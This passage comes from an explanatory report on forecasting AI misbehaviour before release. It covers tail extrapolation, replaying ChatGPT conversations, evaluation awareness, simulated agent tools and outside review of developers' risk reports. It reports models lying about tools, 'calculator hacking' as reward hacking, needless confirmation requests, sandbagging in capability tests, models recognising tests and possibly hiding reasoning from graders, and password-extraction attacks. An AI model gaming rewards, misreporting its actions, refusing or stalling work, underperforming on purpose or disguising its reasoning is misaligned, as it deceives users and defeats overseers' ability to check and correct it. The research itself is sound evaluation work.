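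The size of this bias depends on how far the forecast extrapolates. If the straight line in the worked example were exactly right, fitting the ten highest of 1,000 scores and extrapolating to a million would give an average score equivalent to about 13%, instead of the true 5.4%. For a safety forecast, overestimating the risk is better than underestimating it.

The other sources of error depend on the model. If the true scores curve away from the line, the forecast may be too high or too low. The most dangerous case is a rare group of inputs with a high failure rate. Suppose one query in 100,000 belongs to a group on which the model always fails. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of a million queries would contain about ten. The forecast failure rate for the worst query would still be around 5 to 13%, when the true rate is 100%.

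Jones and colleagues' main assumption, that tests and deployment come from the same distribution, holds in this example but is not enough. The test set must also be large enough to include the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. A better formula wouldn't help, because the scores of the common queries may contain no information about the rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum took real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. So the tendency to overpredict offers little protection against forecasts that are too low on real data.

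### Training a model to fail more predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large pool of inputs at random into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, measure the error, and adjust the model's weights to reduce it.

Training could make such forecasts accurate by making the model fail more often. In an example run from the earlier version of the paper, the forecast for the worst input was 35% before training and the true figure was 93%. After training, both were about 98%. To avoid increasing failures this way, the main experiments use only adjustments that would lower an input's risk score.

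In the first experiment, a password game, a 0.6-billion-parameter model has a secret word in its instructions and must not reveal it. Most of the prompts are moderately effective attempts to extract the word, and about 0.3% are much stronger attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contains none of the stronger attacks. Training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords the model had not trained on. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced the error less than 6-fold. The worst-case risk fell about as much as with ordinary safety training, and the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts changed far less.

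In the second experiment, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal. Most layouts have no traps, but about 1 in 650 is full of them. The new method reduced the squared error of the forecasts 14-fold, but training the agent simply to score well reduced it by about as much. The new method did better only after a further correction to the forecasts, when it reduced the error 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for ordinary training.

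The password result may not hold for larger models. In an early trial with an 8-billion-parameter model, the error fell only about 1.4-fold over three runs, partly because the forecasts were better to begin with. A gentler version of the training typically cut the squared error of a 0.6-billion-parameter model about 3-fold on the toxic WildChat prompts, where nobody had planted a rare group.

A more basic limitation is that the training pool in both main experiments included examples of the rare group. The final tests used new passwords and layouts but not a new kind of attack or trap. A developer who already has examples of a dangerous group can test it directly, so the training would be most valuable if it also made failures predictable on groups missing from the pool. Neither experiment tested whether it does.

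### Which untested inputs these methods reach

Suppose the airline has tested its chatbot on 3,000 refund questions. Tail extrapolation could estimate how bad the worst answer would be across a million similar questions, and importance sampling could estimate how often one particular question gets a harmful answer. Both would improve on a simple count of failures by lowering the uncertainty about $p_{\text{tested}}$, the failure rate on inputs like those in the tests.

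Neither method provides much information about $p_{\text{untested}}$. If none of the 3,000 questions was in Yoruba, or if the airline later lets the chatbot issue refunds, the highest scores in the test set come from situations unlike the new ones. The same problem arises when attackers change their approach after seeing what fails, a case that Jones and colleagues explicitly exclude. Queries that contain a hidden trigger are an extreme example of a rare group, since the model's scores on ordinary queries may look perfectly safe.

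Drawing the test queries from real traffic would cover more of these situations, but only those already common enough to appear in the sample. The methods also need a definition of failure that a judge can apply to each answer. Most of the experiments asked single questions of models that did not reason first, and none tested an agent working through a long task with tools, where one early choice can change all the steps that follow.

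## Forecasting behaviour by replaying real conversations

A developer about to replace one chatbot with another can use the old chatbot's conversations as a large sample of what people ask. Giving those conversations to the new model tests it on real requests, including strange ones that testers would be unlikely to think of. OpenAI has used this method to forecast how several of its models would behave after release, and has compared the forecasts with what the models did in use.

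### How the replay works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start with a random sample of user messages from ChatGPT. For each message, they give the new model the conversation up to and including that message and have it write the next reply. Suppose a customer argued with an airline's old chatbot about a cancelled flight and then asked for a decision in writing. The new model receives the whole argument, including the old chatbot's replies, and answers only the last message.

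A language model then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before. The researchers add anything important to their list, write grading instructions for each behaviour, and have GPT-5 count how often it occurs. After release, they apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model. If $r_c(X\to Y)$ is the rate of behaviour $c$ when model $X$ continues conversations that people had with model $Y$, and $r_c(X)$ is the rate once people are using $X$, the forecast is simply

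$$r_c(X)\approx r_c(X\to Y)$$

Replaying conversations predicts how often a behaviour will occur, but it is little help in predicting which conversation will go wrong. It also covers only one reply at a time, so it can miss problems that build up over several of the new model's own replies. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which about 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and the rest with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues left out conversations from business accounts, from software that connects to the models directly, and from the coding agent Codex, as well as any with an attached file. They also left out conversations from people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts may not hold for these conversations.

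### How good were the forecasts?

For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 20 behaviours, from harassment to lying about tools. They registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but replaced them on 20 April, after the release, because they had made the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the final forecasts were still blind. The forecasts for earlier models are retrospective.

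The table shows seven of the 20 behaviours, including the best and worst forecasts. The figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, in use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
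| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2 is impressive, and a developer would have wanted to know it before release. In the last three rows, the rates were forecast to fall but rose.

OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models behaved badly. These prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three releases, the real rate of a given kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the difficult prompts.

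Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were about extremism, where no model failed on the prompts, so they predicted no direction of change. Without those three cases, simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and the prompts in 7. With the extremism cases included, five cases were predicted correctly only by simulation and none only by the prompts. When small changes are also counted, simulation was right in 20 out of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

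Simulation also forecasts how often behaviours will actually occur, which a set of deliberately difficult prompts can't do directly. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, simply assuming that each rate will stay the same as GPT-5.2's also gives a median error of about 1.5-fold.

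Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this assumption, and the results did not support it. Simulation forecast 11 of the 20 behaviours better, but its average score was slightly worse. The score depends heavily on common behaviours. Simulation's better forecast for lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its worse forecast for fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

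Simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates shifted at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. The larger shifts matter most to a developer. But the developer doesn't know beforehand which behaviours will change, so it can't use simulation for those and the old rates for the rest. If the simulation shows a large increase, it makes sense to investigate it without trusting the exact number.

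### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for information. This is a kind of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the developer wanted. Presumably some part of training rewarded searching, whether or not the search was useful. The user may believe the model looked something up when it only did a calculation.

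Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later simulated that release, their automated search found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have caught it beforehand. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the search works, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most common misbehaviour in the study. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

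To find out why forecasts went wrong, they also had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations. This splits the error into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to 5.2)}=\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4\to 5.2)}$$

The fraction after the equals sign compares GPT-5.4 in use with GPT-5.4 in the simulation, on the same kind of conversation. If it isn't 1, the simulation is unrealistic. The last fraction keeps the model and the simulation the same and changes only the conversations, so it measures how much people's requests had changed. If one factor is too high and the other too low, a forecast may look accurate by luck.

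Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's. They say they have fixed this, which should help, but only forecasts for another release can show how much.

Changes in people's requests caused smaller errors, but successive GPT-5 models have similar uses and users. Even so, the rate of a behaviour often varied more from week to week for one model than between successive models. Updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of that variation. Williams and colleagues now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

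### Why it matters if a model knows it is being tested

Replaying real conversations also helps with the problem of evaluation awareness. A model that detects a test may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use, and the test is then not useful for prediction.

Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. For every group of traditional tests, the copy labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests. It also labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, often because the user was trying out the model or wanted help with homework. OpenAI reports that it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests.

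This could weaken a safety claim. Suppose the airline's chatbot passes 3,000 tests but recognises 98.9% of them as tests, mistaking only 33 for real conversations. If only those 33 are evidence of how it behaves in use, the upper bound on its failure rate in use rises from 0.1% to 8.7%. If it had recognised only 5.1% of the tests, the bound would still be about 0.1%.

The 8.7% is a worst case. A model that can identify a test when asked may not be thinking about it while doing the task, and the detector relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Williams and colleagues therefore also examined GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model wrote that someone was evaluating its alignment in 1.2% of one group of alignment tests, 26.8% of another, and 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned more generally about how it was being overseen in 62% and 76% of the two groups of tests, respectively,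 and 0.12% of real conversations. The rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

In these comparisons, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. A new model might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are somewhat reassuring because they used GPT-5.2's conversations, and GPT-5.4 mentioned being evaluated in 2.7 of every 100,000 simulated replies, compared with 2.2 in real use.

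### Does awareness change behaviour?

The evidence that models can recognise tests is much stronger than the evidence that recognising them changes how models behave. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites mixed results. In experiments from 2025, models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested, but Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that awareness had only a limited effect.

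Heidari and colleagues studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In each model, they found a direction in the internal activations that separates test prompts from real users' prompts, with a discrimination score above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers did not mention being tested, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did.

Models may often recognise tests without saying so, in which case searching their reasoning for the word "test" would miss most cases. But the direction may partly reflect style, since test prompts and casual chat differ in many ways, and it was mostly no more strongly linked to what the models wrote than a random direction was. Adding the direction to a model's activations did make it mention testing more often, but this doesn't show that the direction affects how safely the model behaves.

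*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) provides a more direct check for one kind of behaviour. The study compared 15 models' reasoning when a hint about someone's preference came from the user and when it came through a tool. The difference remained without the answers in which a model seemed to think it was being tested, and for three models it grew. Awareness of being tested that the models never wrote down could still have affected the result.

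Awareness of being tested can also make a model look less safe than it is, as may have happened with GPT-6 Astra. So when a developer learns that a model recognised a test, they know the result is less informative, but not whether the model is safer or less safe than it looked.

Outsiders also have less evidence, because companies often publish only a summary of a model's reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.8, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports clear awareness of being tested in 5.1% of the full reasoning traces but only 2.6% of the summaries.

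### Agents and simulated tools

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its actions depend on files and web pages that may no longer exist. An unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast, as the real break-ins during Anthropic's exercises showed.

Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 play the part of the tools. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex with GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of each. When GPT-5.5 ran a command, the simulator made up a plausible result, with the help of:

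- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run many commands for real
- a database of past commands and their results
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

They then showed a GPT-5.4 judge one real and one simulated version of the same turn and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all of it. Guessing would give 50%.

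This is a strong result for realism, though the judge and the simulator were the same model and may have overlooked the same flaws. The original session also helps least when the new model acts differently from the old one, which is a problem because developers most need to forecast the behaviour of stronger models that try new approaches.

A realistic simulation should also reproduce the real rates of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions, the rates were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. The simulation forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but Williams and colleagues don't compare that forecast with what GPT-5.5 did after release. The evidence for agents therefore covers how faithful the simulation is, but not yet whether it predicts how a new model will behave.

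### Forecasting from public conversations

Only the developer has recent private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use the method by repeating it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to make public. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better on a given behaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

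Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested five OpenAI models this way. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1 at about the same rate as in real use, even though nothing like it existed when people wrote the conversations. So old requests can reveal a new fault. However, the forecasts were imprecise, and 95% of them had errors of up to about 11-fold. They can separate common failures from very rare ones, but they can't show whether a failure will become twice as common.

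Outside researchers usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader increased the average error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error grew much more for answers that conceal uncertainty, which are easier to detect when the grader can see the uncertainty in the reasoning.

Forecasts were worst for six behaviours connected with tools and long tasks, such as claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. That figure can't have been calculated in the same way as the 3.6-fold average, which includes the same six behaviours, so the finding that these forecasts were worse is more reliable than the size of the gap. The weakness is unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

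Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of the prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each answer was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also appear in a published ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and for these the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97). This may be because ordinary chats reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall scores depend mostly on ordinary faults such as invented facts. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. GPT-5.4 may also judge other OpenAI models leniently. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

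### Rare failures, new uses and graders' mistakes

A replay can only find failures that occur in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at failures that occur in about 1 in 200,000 messages. Tail extrapolation or importance sampling might help detect rarer failures, but Williams and colleagues leave that for later work.

They also searched 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. If the search catches every behaviour that occurs at least ten times, and there are at most ten new kinds to find, this result rules out any that occurs in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. At ChatGPT's scale, a behaviour just below that rate could still occur about 70,000 times a day.

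New uses are a harder problem than rare ones, because a larger sample doesn't help. Replay comes close to a random sample of real use, which would give a developer the best evidence. It includes wordings, languages and subjects that testers would have left out, and so greatly reduces $u$, the share of use unlike anything in the tests. But it can't include requests that people will make only because the new model exists. If the airline's next chatbot can issue refunds, no past conversation shows it issuing one, and customers who hear about the change will start asking for different things. Williams and colleagues warn that their results should not reassure anyone about sudden changes in what a model can do.

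Finally, the forecasts are only as good as the graders. A grader that finds a share $s$ of the real cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless replies will report a rate of

$$r_{\text{measured}}=s\,r+f\,(1-r)$$

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies. A grader that finds every case but also flags one harmless reply in 10,000 will flag about 20, both in the simulation and after release. The forecast will look perfect even though it is twice the true rate. If the grader misses nearly every case ($s$ is close to zero) because the behaviour is a kind of deception it can't recognise, both figures may be reassuringly low.

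OpenAI had checked its graders before the study, but several of them rely on the model's written reasoning to determine what it intended. If future models leave important steps out of this reasoning or learn to disguise them, the forecasts and the later measurements will both be wrong.

### What outside reviewers can conclude

OpenAI staff made all the forecasts from private data. Outsiders judging a developer's safety claims mostly have to rely on evidence the developer selects.

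Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. The argument rests partly on how the models behaved in tests, but the report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The company also acknowledges that models might deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous abilities (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

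METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

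Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They also weren't confident that the methods would have revealed a higher risk, and a reassuring report is weak evidence if it would have looked much the same had the risk been higher.

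Access also affected what Jurkovic and colleagues concluded. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much more access, including extensive private data, when it reviewed another part of the same report, on the risks of AI automating research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Reviewers can therefore accept a developer's overall conclusion and still dispute an important step. Because the subject is different, this doesn't show that more access leads to more disagreement.

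As with the phone agents, an argument that relies on limited ability gets weaker as models become more capable. To replace it, reviewers would need evidence about what capable models tend to do. Forecasts of misbehaviour could provide some of that evidence, because a reviewer can compare them with the outcome without accepting the developer's interpretation of its tests. The developer would have to publish figures for both the forecasts and the outcomes, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, and let someone else check the graders.
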